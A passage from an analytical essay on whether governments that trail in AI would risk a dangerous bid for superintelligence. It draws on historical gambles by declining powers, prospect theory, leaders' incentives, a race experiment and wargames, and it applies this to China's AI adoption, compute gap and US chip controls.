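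Gareev would have paid for the program partly through cuts. *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2002) lists these as a smaller army, fewer troops in Eastern Europe and no more aircraft carriers. By contrast, *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987), a CIA assessment, attributes Ogarkov's removal to his aggressive demands for more military spending. Both accounts may be right, since a crash program needs money before the cuts save any.

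The program would probably have failed. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that the Soviet Union's great technological efforts of the 1950s coincided with its fastest growth relative to its rivals, and by the 1980s its economy had almost stalled. The military already took 20 billion of the 25 billion rubles the country spent on science. Meanwhile, Western and Japanese companies were increasingly developing technology together, and Soviet firms had no part in this. One study of information technology and biotechnology counted about 6 new alliances between firms each year in the early 1970s and 271 a year in the mid-1980s.

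Espionage did not make up for that isolation. Vladimir Putin, a KGB officer at the time, recalled that agents who stole Western technology grew frustrated because the Soviet economy could not absorb it. A state that hoped to close a gap in AI diffusion by stealing models would likewise still need firms and armed forces that could use them.

Gorbachev at first raised military spending, escalated the war in Afghanistan and tried to speed up growth with the help of the defense industries. In October 1986 he told the Politburo that another round of the arms race would be beyond the Soviet Union's capabilities and that the country would lose it. By 1988 his attempt to revive the economy had clearly failed, and the budget deficit had grown from 2.4 to 8.8 percent of output in two years. That December he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops without waiting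 for the West to do the same.

Brooks and Wohlforth attribute this *retrenchment*, or deliberate reduction of foreign and military commitments, mainly to economic causes. Their best evidence comes from hard-liners, who disliked Gorbachev's ideas but saw the same figures. Marshal Dmitry Yazov took part in the attempted coup against Gorbachev in 1991, yet he later said the Soviet Union "simply lacked the power" to oppose the Western alliance. Many hard-liners fought particular concessions, but Brooks and Wohlforth found no general strategy that the hard-liners could have adopted instead. They conclude that retrenchment was the most likely response to decline, though others were possible.

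Robert English, in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, objects that this leaves too small a role for the reformers who had developed new ideas about foreign policy. The political scientist Archie Brown also rejects the economic explanation as a great oversimplification. In an interview with Rorotoko, he notes that the Soviet Union kept competing in the 1950s and 1960s, when the United States was clearly stronger, so military weakness cannot explain why it stopped after reaching parity. Economic trouble should have led to radical economic reform, but Gorbachev gave priority to politics and foreign policy and accepted the idea of a market economy only in 1990. Brown credits new ideas, bold leadership and the great power of Gorbachev's office.

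These explanations are partly compatible, because economic pressure can make an old policy impossible without determining what replaces it. But Brooks and Wohlforth's explanation implies that most governments in that position would have cut back, while Brown's implies that a different general secretary might have tried something like Gareev's program. The hard-liners' testimony favors Brooks and Wohlforth, but English suspects that some officers supported the policy to protect their careers, and people who have lost a contest may find it comforting to remember it as unwinnable.

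The Soviet Union could risk retreating partly because it had nuclear weapons, which Brooks and Wohlforth describe as a margin of safety. This supports Fearon's view that a nuclear power can fall far behind without its rivals being able to dictate to it. However, retreating turned out much worse than Gorbachev had hoped. The Soviet Union lost Eastern Europe in 1989, and although its weapons protected it from invasion, they could not stop it from breaking up two years later. Leaders who blame the retreat for that collapse will expect a worse outcome from holding back themselves.

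### Why three gambled and one did not

| Case | Fallback as leaders saw it | Odds as leaders saw them | Time pressure | Threats against the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1941 | Strangulation by embargo | Good in one battle, unknown in a long war | About a year | A long war with a stronger power |
| Soviet Union, 1962 | Years of vulnerability | Good enough to begin, revised midway | Moderate | American warnings, after shipments had begun |
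| Pakistan, after 1971 | Lasting inferiority to India | Uncertain, but no need to finish first | A fear that India would get the bomb | Sanctions, applied unevenly, and military threats |
| Soviet Union, 1980s | Costly retreat, with little risk of invasion | Poor for a crash program | A technological gap that grew every year | No threat aimed specifically at a crash program |

Bad alternatives help to explain what Japan and Pakistan did, but they don't explain why Khrushchev gambled and Gorbachev held back, since the Soviet Union had better prospects under Khrushchev. Khrushchev also had a cheap shortcut, because the missiles already existed and he could bring them home if the plan went wrong. Gorbachev had no shortcut that his economy could support. A bid for superintelligence would usually be closer to Gareev's expensive program, unless the state could copy or steal most of what it needed.

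None of the gamblers had a good estimate of their chance of final success. Nagano was specific about the opening battle but vague about the rest of the war, and Khrushchev changed his estimate after he had committed himself. A government considering a bid for superintelligence could make the same mistake if it carefully estimated its chance of building a powerful system but paid little attention to what would happen next.

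Time pressure did not always favor gambling either, because a state must still have the means to attempt a gamble. Japan's leaders thought they had to fight before their oil ran out and the American navy grew. The Soviet Union's position also worsened each year, but its decline used up the resources that a crash program would have needed.

Deterrence failed in all three gambles, which is partly an effect of how the cases were chosen, since a threat that works leaves no gamble to study. The failures had different causes. American pressure on Japan made restraint less attractive, Kennedy's warning came after the Soviet operation had started, and Washington relaxed its sanctions on Pakistan when it needed a favor. Better policies might have avoided each of these problems, so the cases do not prove that threats are useless against a state that is losing. (Psychologists have another explanation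 for such failures, which is that people facing a loss become more willing to take risks.)

### What the gamblers put at risk

Japan's war killed millions of people, many of them in countries that had no say in the decision, but it did not endanger humanity as a whole. Pakistan risked sanctions and an attack on its facilities, and its success created a lasting danger of nuclear war in South Asia. Gareev's program would mainly have wasted money. Only the gamble in Cuba exposed the Soviet Union and the rest of the world to a disaster comparable to losing control of a superintelligence.

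Even that comparison is imperfect, because Kennedy and Khrushchev could end the crisis by agreeing to end it. If a state lost control of a superintelligence, its rivals might be unable to stop the system even if they were willing to cooperate. Still, the two leaders did not have complete control in 1962. According to JFK: The Last Speech, it was partly luck that a Soviet submarine did not fire a nuclear weapon at an American ship.

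These cases therefore provide little evidence about C, the value that governments place on avoiding a shared catastrophe. Tojo's willingness to risk Japan's defeat doesn't show that he would have risked human extinction. Khrushchev's withdrawal suggests that a leader may take a global danger seriously once it is close and visible, but he had helped create the danger before he saw it clearly. A government that tried to build superintelligence might get no such warning, or get it only after losing control of the system.

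### Losing states that adapted

Famous gambles give a misleading impression of how losing states behave, because Pearl Harbor and the Cuban missile crisis attract far more attention than a government that trims its budget. The fact that three of the four states above took a large risk is therefore not evidence of how common such gambles are.

MacDonald and Parent's study of declining powers reduces this problem by starting with cases of decline instead of wars. They looked for every case since 1870 in which a great power fell in rank by share of economic output and stayed down for at least five years, and found eighteen. *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, their Belfer Center summary of the study, reports that the declining power retrenched in eleven to fifteen of those cases, depending on how strictly one defines retrenchment. War broke out near the time of the drop in only one to four cases.

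The declining powers also behaved more cautiously on average than other great powers:

| Measure | Declining great powers | Other great powers |
|---|---|---|
| Change in military personnel over five years | −0.8% | +2.1% |
| Change in military spending over five years | +2.2% | +8.4% |

Declining great powers were 26 percent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state, and less likely to escalate the disputes they entered. The faster a state declined, the more it tended to cut back. Great powers in steep decline also signed an average of 3.6 new alliance agreements over five years, compared with 1.75 for the average great power. This evidence counts against the view that a sudden decline makes a state more aggressive.

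MacDonald and Parent add that six of the fifteen retrenching states regained their former rank, while none of the other three did. This is limited support for retrenchment because the comparison group is so small. If six of the eighteen states had recovered by chance, the probability that none of those three would be among them is about 27 percent. States that expected to recover may also have found it easier to cut back.

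The averages could hide a minority of more dangerous states. The American Interest (2018) challenges the usual assumption that a power that wants to overturn the existing order is more dangerous when it is rising than when it is declining. Japan in 1941 wanted to change the order in Asia and saw its chance slipping away. A declining power that is satisfied with the existing order has less reason to take risks.

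The study's eighteen cases are all great powers, so they could not include Pakistan. The study also measures economic decline, while many of the gamblers were worried about a different kind of weakness. Khrushchev was worried about missiles, although the Soviet economy had grown rapidly in the 1950s. A state that is behind in frontier AI could likewise have a healthy economy and still fear a rival's sudden military advantage. MacDonald and Parent's results are less reassuring about such a state than about one in ordinary economic decline.

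Retrenchment also does not rule out a technological gamble. Britain gave up its rule over India in 1947, the same year its government secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. Gareev's plan combined cuts to the armed forces with a crash program in microelectronics. A state falling behind in AI could similarly reduce its commitments abroad, avoid wars, and put the savings into a bid for superintelligence.

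## Allowing for how people behave when they are behind

Comparing expected values shows which choice would serve the state, but the people choosing may react badly to losing, and they have their own careers and lives to protect. Either could lead a government to accept more risk than the comparison justifies, although some of the same habits of mind make people more cautious.

### A sure loss or a gamble

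Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, asked people to choose between losing 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and taking an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble has a larger expected loss, 3,200 pounds, but 92 percent of people took it. When the same amounts were gains, 80 percent preferred the certain 3,000. The money was imaginary, though 3,000 pounds was about a month's income for a typical Israeli family.

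The two psychologists concluded that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a *reference point*, which is usually what they have or expect to have. Each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. A loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, and people give extra weight to outcomes that are certain.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated the size of these effects. For their typical participant, a gain of x is worth x^0.88 and a loss of x is worth −2.25x^0.88. Losing 4,000 therefore feels 1.29 times as bad as losing 3,000, although the loss is 1.33 times as large. That difference alone is too small to make the gamble attractive, but people also treat an 80 percent chance of a loss as if it were about 67 percent. The gamble then feels only 0.86 times as bad as the sure loss (0.67 × 1.29), so most people take it.

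A trailing government seems to face a similar choice, since holding back means accepting a loss and a bid for superintelligence offers a chance to avoid it. But the worst loss in the laboratory gamble was only a third larger than the sure loss, while a bid for superintelligence can end in something far worse than decline. Kahneman and Tversky noted that a person's fear of losses may rise sharply when a loss would be large enough to force him to sell his house.

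### What leaders regard as normal

Prospect theory can replace expected value in the earlier calculation of the highest risk of losing control that a state would tolerate. The table uses Tversky and Kahneman's values for gains and losses, the same two hypothetical states, a 30 percent chance of winning and a C of 2.

| What leaders compare outcomes with | Tolerable risk, mild decline | Tolerable risk, steep decline |
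|---|---|---|
| Their present prospects (the fallback) | 1% | 10% |
| A better position, worth 0.5 | 10% | 23% |
| The position a safe win would bring | 20% | 31% |
| No reference point (expected value) | 16% | 26% |

Prospect theory predicts more reckless choices than expected value does only if these leaders regard a very high position as normal. In the first two rows it predicts more caution, because losing control is also a loss, and losses count more than twice as much as gains. Leaders who have accepted their country's decline also see a failed bid as a new loss. Kahneman and Tversky similarly wrote that a person who has not made peace with his losses will accept gambles he would otherwise refuse.

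The table leaves out people's tendency to overweight small chances. Including it lowers the 10 percent figure for mild decline to about 6 percent, because leaders would then exaggerate the small chance of disaster. However, people do this mainly when someone tells them the odds. Hertwig and colleagues, in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), found that people who learn the odds by repeated trials tend to give rare events too little weight. No government has lost control of a superintelligence, so officials who rely on experience may worry too little about losing control.

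Political scientists have used prospect theory to explain real decisions. Rose McDermott's *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (1998) applies it to President Carter's attempt in April 1980 to rescue American hostages in Iran. She argues that Carter chose a risky military operation to regain the standing that he had lost at home and his country had lost abroad since the hostages were taken. The mission failed, and eight American servicemen died. In *Balancing Risks* (2004), Jeffrey Taliaferro argues that great powers take on dangerous ventures in distant regions mainly to avoid losing power or prestige, and that they persist when those ventures go badly. One of his cases is Japan in 1940 and 1941.

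A weakness of these explanations is that nobody knows in advance which reference point a government will use. *Prospect Theory in International Relations* calls identifying it one of the hardest parts of applying the theory to crises. By April 1980 the hostages had been captive for more than five months, and Carter might have come to see that as normal. If he had done nothing, a scholar could have said that he had adjusted to his losses. The theory can therefore explain either decision afterward, but it can't predict which one he would make. In the table, moving the reference point changes the mildly declining state's tolerance from 1 to 20 percent. An assessor can reduce the problem by relying on what leaders said about their country's rightful place before they had to choose.

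Levy (1997), in *Prospect theory, rational choice, and international relations*, raises two further difficulties. Foreign policy rarely offers a risk-free option, because even leaving things as they are is a gamble. This applies to AI too. A state that holds back might catch up as the technology slowly spreads, or it might fall further behind as its rivals' growth compounds. Without a certain loss to avoid, leaders have one less reason to prefer a bid for superintelligence. Levy also points out that psychologists tested these ideas on individuals, while governments decide in groups. A cabinet might restrain a leader who can't accept decline, or its members might feel the same way.

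### Leaders who will fall anyway

A leader can also gamble out of calculated self-interest. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, study leaders who continue wars that their own people would be better off ending. The public can't easily tell whether a war is worth fighting, so it judges by results and removes leaders who lose. A leader who already expects to be removed has little more to fear from a larger defeat, and an unlikely victory might save him. Economists use *gambling for resurrection* to describe similar behavior by insolvent banks, whose owners keep the gains if a very risky investment succeeds and leave most of the extra losses to others if it fails.

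For a state in mild decline with a 12 percent chance of winning, a bid is a mistake even with perfect safety, because the bid is worth 0.296 and holding back is worth 0.3. But holding back is worth nothing to a leader who cares only about staying in office and will lose it unless the bid succeeds, so he would bid even with a 1 percent chance of winning.

Most leaders presumably care about their country as well. Suppose a leader gives equal weight to the country's future and his own, and the country's chance of winning is 30 percent. If removal from office counts as 0, the value of the fallback halves to 0.15 and the value of a failed bid halves to 0.1. If he fears a loss of control as much for himself as for the country, the risk he will tolerate rises from 16 to 24 percent. It rises to about 37 percent if he expects his enemies to kill him after a defeat, because a catastrophe would then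 be no worse for him personally than losing.

Leaders' fates after a defeat therefore matter as much as whether they lose office. In *War and Punishment*, Goemans (2000) argues that governments making decisions about war take into account what would happen to their leaders afterward. In his account, a democratic leader who loses modestly can usually retire in safety, and a dictator can often suppress his opponents and survive. Leaders of regimes in between are in the most danger. They have made enemies by excluding much of the population from power, but they can't reliably repress those enemies, so even a modest defeat may bring exile, prison or death.

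Germany in the First World War is his main example of such a regime. In February 1917 it resumed sinking merchant ships without warning, a practice it had curbed after American protests. This was likely to bring the United States into the war, and did two months later. Fear of what would follow a compromise peace may explain the decision, but bad forecasting may too. The navy's planners had promised that Britain would give in within five months, and a leader who believed them could have approved the sinkings without a selfish motive.

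Prorok (2013) adds that, in civil wars, the leaders with reason to gamble are those whom their own side blames for the war, since they are the most likely to suffer for losing it. A new leader can blame a predecessor. The Soviet economy had been slowing for two decades when Gorbachev took office, so retreat may have been easier for him than for the leaders who had presided over the slowdown.

Sudduth (2020) observes in *Leader culpability and coups during civil war* that many theories of war assume leaders act on their fear of punishment, but that scholars know very little about how leaders are actually punished during a war. This leaves a gap in the evidence for the claims above.

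The motive is also weaker in an AI race than in a losing war. An army's collapse can bring down a government in weeks, while a shortfall in AI diffusion takes years to show and voters may never notice it. Building superintelligence is also slow, so a leader who faces removal next year can't count on it to save him. And losing control of it could kill even a leader who could have safely gone into exile after losing a war. Gambling for resurrection is therefore most plausible for a leader who has staked his reputation on winning the race, can't retire safely, and already has a program close to success.

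### An experiment with a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han report a direct test of whether people cut corners when they are losing a technological race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies, and 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 338 participants. Their average age was 28, and 44 percent were South African.

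Each participant played the part of a company racing against one other. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also paid more at once:

| Choices in a round | Player's earnings | Rival's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 1 | 1 |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | 2.4 | 0.6 |
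| Player safe, rival unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Both unsafe | 2 | 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players could see the gap between them throughout.

A winner or a tied player, but not a loser, might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of the player's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, a winner who had chosen unsafe development half the time faced a 30 percent risk.

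Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, and the results supported neither. They expected fewer unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but players chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time in both groups. They also expected players' general appetite for risk to predict their behavior. Each participant had earlier picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed payment to a coin flip between 2 and 70 units, but this choice barely predicted how they behaved in the race.

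The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after seeing players behave differently than the original model predicted. Its members chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time. The group differed from each of the others by about a third of a standard deviation, which is a small to moderate difference.

The findings about falling behind come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers devised after the registered predictions had failed. In the strongest result, if a player had just chosen safe development and the rival unsafe, the player's odds of choosing unsafe development next were 83 percent higher than if both had chosen safe. That would raise a probability of 50 percent to about 65 percent.

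Fernández Domingos and Han also conclude that falling behind increases unsafe choices and being ahead reduces them. Their own estimates support a narrower claim. In their fullest analysis, the effect of the gap depends on what both players did in the previous round:

| Previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe choice for each step further behind |
|---|---|
| Both safe | +34% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | +8% |
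| Player unsafe, rival safe | −16% |
| Both unsafe | −19% |

The first figure is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the analysis ignores what players did in the first round. The contrast between players who had just been safe and players who had just been unsafe is firmer (p = 0.011). So the experiment gives some evidence that cautious players abandon caution when they fall behind, but none that players who were already taking risks took more of them. If the analysis assumes that the gap matters equally in every situation, being behind has no clear effect.

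To explain the pattern, the researchers built a model in which simple strategies spread through a population when they earn more. The most successful strategy starts with an unsafe choice when the maximum risk is 60 percent and with a safe choice when it is 90 percent. In both cases it then copies the rival, so a player's behavior depends on the rival's, as it did in the experiment.

### From volunteers to governments

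Even the clearest version of the result may not reflect a bias. Suppose that in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, the rival has made one unsafe choice and both players are otherwise safe. A player who stays safe loses by half a step and earns 8.6 units. One unsafe choice would produce a tie, with a 10 percent risk of a setback and expected earnings of 54 units, so a player maximizing expected earnings would take that risk.

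The experiment's rules make catching up attractive because losers can't suffer a setback, as in the game-theoretic models where even states with no hope of winning race. A government would face a harder decision, since a failed bid can be costly and dangerous. Setbacks in the experiment also hurt only the player who caused them, whereas a loss of control would harm every country. Governments could be more careful than the players because they would share in any disaster, or less careful because most of the harm would fall on others.

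Players behaved similarly whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, which is harder to explain as careful calculation. If both players were always safe for nine rounds, each would earn 59 units. If both were always unsafe, each could expect 27 units at a maximum risk of 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent. If they had been weighing that difference, they should have chosen the unsafe option somewhat less often at 90 percent. Governments might likewise pay less attention to the size of the risk than to what a rival has just done. But the players were deciding quickly, for a few pounds, while a government would have advisers, months of preparation and far more to lose.

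Professionals competing for large rewards also take more risks when they trail, up to a point. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (2012), which Fernández Domingos and Han cite, Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero studied weightlifters, who must announce the weight they will attempt before each lift. Those just behind the leaders took the most risk, and those further down took less. This matches the models in which a state slightly behind has the most to gain by neglecting safety. But an athlete who fails a lift loses a medal at worst, so the study is weak evidence of how a state's leaders treat a risk of catastrophe.

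### Exercises about AI crises

Exercises in which people play government leaders come closer to the real decision. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots. Participants learn that China has begun a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, an American company says it has already reached AGI and asks for government help. Participants then advise the president on how to respond.

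Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about dangers to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage favored more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

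The United States wasn't behind in this scenario, so the exercise is about the fear of losing a lead. It also can't show that this fear changed anyone's judgment, because people who care less about catastrophe would recommend racing anyway. Girven sees the series of exercises as a growing body of evidence about how people reason under deep uncertainty. It would be better evidence of whether being behind changes people's judgment if the organizers randomly gave half the groups a version in which the United States was behind and compared the two halves' advice.

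In Intelligence Rising, a game that academics have run since 2019, teams representing governments and technology companies spend four to five hours developing ever more powerful AI, and some fall behind. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a radically transformative system. The designers say this concern has grown over time.

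That is a different gamble from a bid for superintelligence. It suggests that a desperate state might try to stop the race rather than win it, which the earlier calculation also implied for a state with very poor odds. But "sometimes" is not a rate, and players don't suffer the consequences of a war they start in a game. The game is more useful for finding options that planners have overlooked than for estimating how often a government would choose them.

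### Which way each effect moves the tolerable risk

These effects change how much risk a state's leaders *will* tolerate, though not how much the state *should* tolerate. They therefore matter to a rival trying to predict a bid for superintelligence or an adviser trying to prevent one.

Loss aversion lowers the risk leaders will tolerate if they have accepted their country's position, but raises it if they think their country belongs at the top. Overweighting small chances of disaster also lowers it, while ignoring dangers that have never happened raises it.

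A leader who expects to lose power may take a long shot to keep it, which is called gambling for resurrection. This makes a country that is behind in AI more likely to gamble on superintelligence, especially if its leader is blamed for the decline and can't retire safely. Giving defeated leaders a secure retirement would reduce the danger without changing the military balance.

The experiment suggests that a state that has been cautious and is slipping behind will accept more risk, especially once it sees its rival cutting corners. The results can't be used to estimate the increase in percentage points, and they give no reason to expect the same of a state that is far behind.

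Treating AI mainly as a contest with a rival also raises the tolerable risk if it leads officials to think less about catastrophe and so set C lower. Bypassing normal procedures removes the reviewers who might have found that the true risk was already above the tolerable level, even if it doesn't raise that level.

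## Applying the assessment to China, the United States and Russia

Nobody can directly measure a country's chance of reaching superintelligence first or the value of its fallback, but figures on adoption, chips and models show roughly how large both are and which way they are moving. These figures are most useful for assessing China, which trails in frontier AI but still has enough chips and talent to consider a bid for superintelligence.

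### China's adoption of AI

The Chinese government puts most of its public effort into AI diffusion. Its AI Plus policy of August 2025 calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent "penetration" by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The policy doesn't specify exactly how to measure penetration, which makes it easier for officials to declare success. According to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), officials want deep domestic use that the state can monitor and steer at every level of the economy.

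Many Chinese people already use AI. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao alone has 345 million monthly users (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi 2026, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*), about a quarter of the population.

China is further ahead in factory automation. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, more than in the rest of the world combined. American factories installed about 34,000. Most of these machines repeat programmed movements, so the count is a poor measure of AI diffusion, but it does show that Chinese firms have the engineers to automate and are used to doing so. Ding considers this more important than having excellent laboratories.

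On this evidence, China is not heading for slow defeat, and it has nuclear weapons, which Fearon expects to protect even a much poorer state from conquest. Its fallback should therefore be much better than that of the steeply declining state in the earlier examples.

### China's distance from the frontier

China trails the United States at the frontier, though its models are close. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the leading American laboratories six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts. China has kept the gap small partly by copying, which can't put it in front. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models for distillation.

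The gap in hardware is much wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the site is running about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. A 910C does about three-quarters of the work of an H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. Horinger has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, though the figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times Horinger's computing power. Two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, but three sites of Horinger's size would together have only about a fifth of Colossus 2's computing power.

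China can't close this gap quickly. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) expects Huawei to produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia and considers it unlikely to catch up by 2030. Huawei's worst shortage today is of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy. Chinese factories should make far more of this memory by 2028, but by then the weakness of Huawei's chips will matter more than the memory shortage. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory that year as it could get at home, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

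Electricity is the one input China has in abundance, and Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, think it could help narrow the gap. China still trails in data center capacity, which Everlyn and colleagues put at a little over 24 gigawatts at the end of 2026, compared with 56 in the United States.

The odds of a bid depend mainly on how much faster the extra chips make American research. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China, while Wang says about seven. A leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as a leading Chinese one, because more laboratories share the American total. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of chips, so Parrack thinks this advantage makes the American laboratory about 1.9 times as fast when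 the two have equally capable AI.

A Chinese government could pool the chips of several companies, but if it put half the country's computing power into a bid, only half would be left for factories, offices and the armed forces. If the United States matched the research effort chip for chip, it would have 17 times as much computing power as China for everything else, up from nine. A failed bid would therefore leave China with less of the diffusion on which its fallback depends.

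People inside the industry don't rate China's chances highly. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports an estimate that Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave at a conference in Beijing that January. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the top American laboratories within three to five years below 20 percent. He was talking about ordinary competition between companies, but a bid for superintelligence made today from the same position could hardly have much better odds. The calculations below use 10 percent.

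### What the chip controls change

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies have partly got around this by renting chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, with 2.8 million forecast by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is nearly the capacity of Colossus 2 and more than that of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by the end of March, which equal about 690,000 H100s.

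A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes much of this route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips if they know a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, and linked data centers count as one. Data centers that already serve such customers have until February 17, 2027 to get a license. The rule also restricts chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

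Losing access to rented chips would resemble Japan's loss of oil in 1941 more closely than earlier export controls did, because a company that rents chips loses all of that computing power when the service ends. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. That would widen the gap at the frontier and so reduce China's odds.

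Still, the deadline gives Beijing little reason to gamble before February. Ninety days is too short for a country that is behind to build superintelligence, and the owners of the chips could cut off access as soon as they noticed the attempt. Rented computing power is useful for staying competitive, but a government could not safely rely on it to build superintelligence.

Chinese chips can replace some of what the controls take away, more easily for running models than for training them. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode. In an older analysis, SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek's models still ran mostly on Western hardware and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. The food-delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model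 on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible and how close China is to training frontier models entirely on its own hardware.

This difference matters because diffusion depends on running models, while winning at the frontier depends on training them. Both require computing power, so the controls hurt China's fallback as well as its odds of winning at the frontier, but Huawei is better placed to repair the damage to the fallback than the damage to the odds.

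How long the damage lasts depends on American policy and Chinese factories. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than China under two policies. Under the looser one, American cloud companies rent computing power to Chinese customers. Under the stricter one, Washington enforces its limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws permission to sell China the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip.

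| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows quickly | Gap in 2030 if it grows slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 5 times | 17 times |

Rhodium Group expects something in between, because the White House is unlikely to commit fully to either policy.

China has a reason to be patient in three of the table's four cases, because the gap is smaller in 2030 than in 2027. The gap does not shrink if strict controls coincide with slow growth in Chinese chip production. Beijing is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and a government that expects this investment to succeed should wait. It would have much more reason to hurry if it came to believe that its chip program had failed.

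To see how changes in the odds and the fallback combine, suppose China's fallback (L) is worth 0.5, a failed bid (F) is worth 0.45, and C is 2. These numbers are again illustrative.

| Effect of American policy | L | F | Chance of winning | Highest tolerable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.45 | 10% | 2% |
| Controls lower only the odds | 0.5 | 0.45 | 5% | None |
| Controls lower only the fallback | 0.4 | 0.35 | 10% | 5% |
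| Controls lower both | 0.4 | 0.35 | 5% | None |
| Controls lower both, and a bid costs China little more | 0.4 | 0.38 | 5% | 7% |
| China gains access that it would lose by bidding | 0.55 | 0.45 | 10% | None |

"None" means that a bid would be a mistake even if superintelligence were perfectly safe. Tighter controls usually discourage a bid because lowering China's odds of winning matters more than worsening its fallback. The fifth row is the exception. If the United States had already withheld everything it could, China would have less to lose by bidding, and it could tolerate more than three times as much risk even with half the chance of winning.

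The last row is the best argument for Rhodium Group's looser policy. American companies could rent computing power to Chinese customers and cut them off if Beijing started a bid for superintelligence. Selling chips gives less control, because China would keep them. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. That would improve both China's fallback and its odds of success in a bid. Renting is also hard to police, because the supplier would have to distinguish a bid from ordinary research when the customer had strong reason to disguise it.

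### Whether China is racing

A motive and some means don't show that a government has decided to act. In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from American technology companies, which benefit if officials fear China.

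Chinese spending fits this reading. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers compete on other kinds of progress because of both constraints on their industry and Beijing's priorities. They still publish many of their best models, which a government trying to win alone would probably stop.

The most direct evidence on the other side comes from companies. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point and artificial superintelligence the final goal. In his roadmap, AI first learns from people, then acts for them, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years to AI and cloud infrastructure, and Wu said it would spend more.

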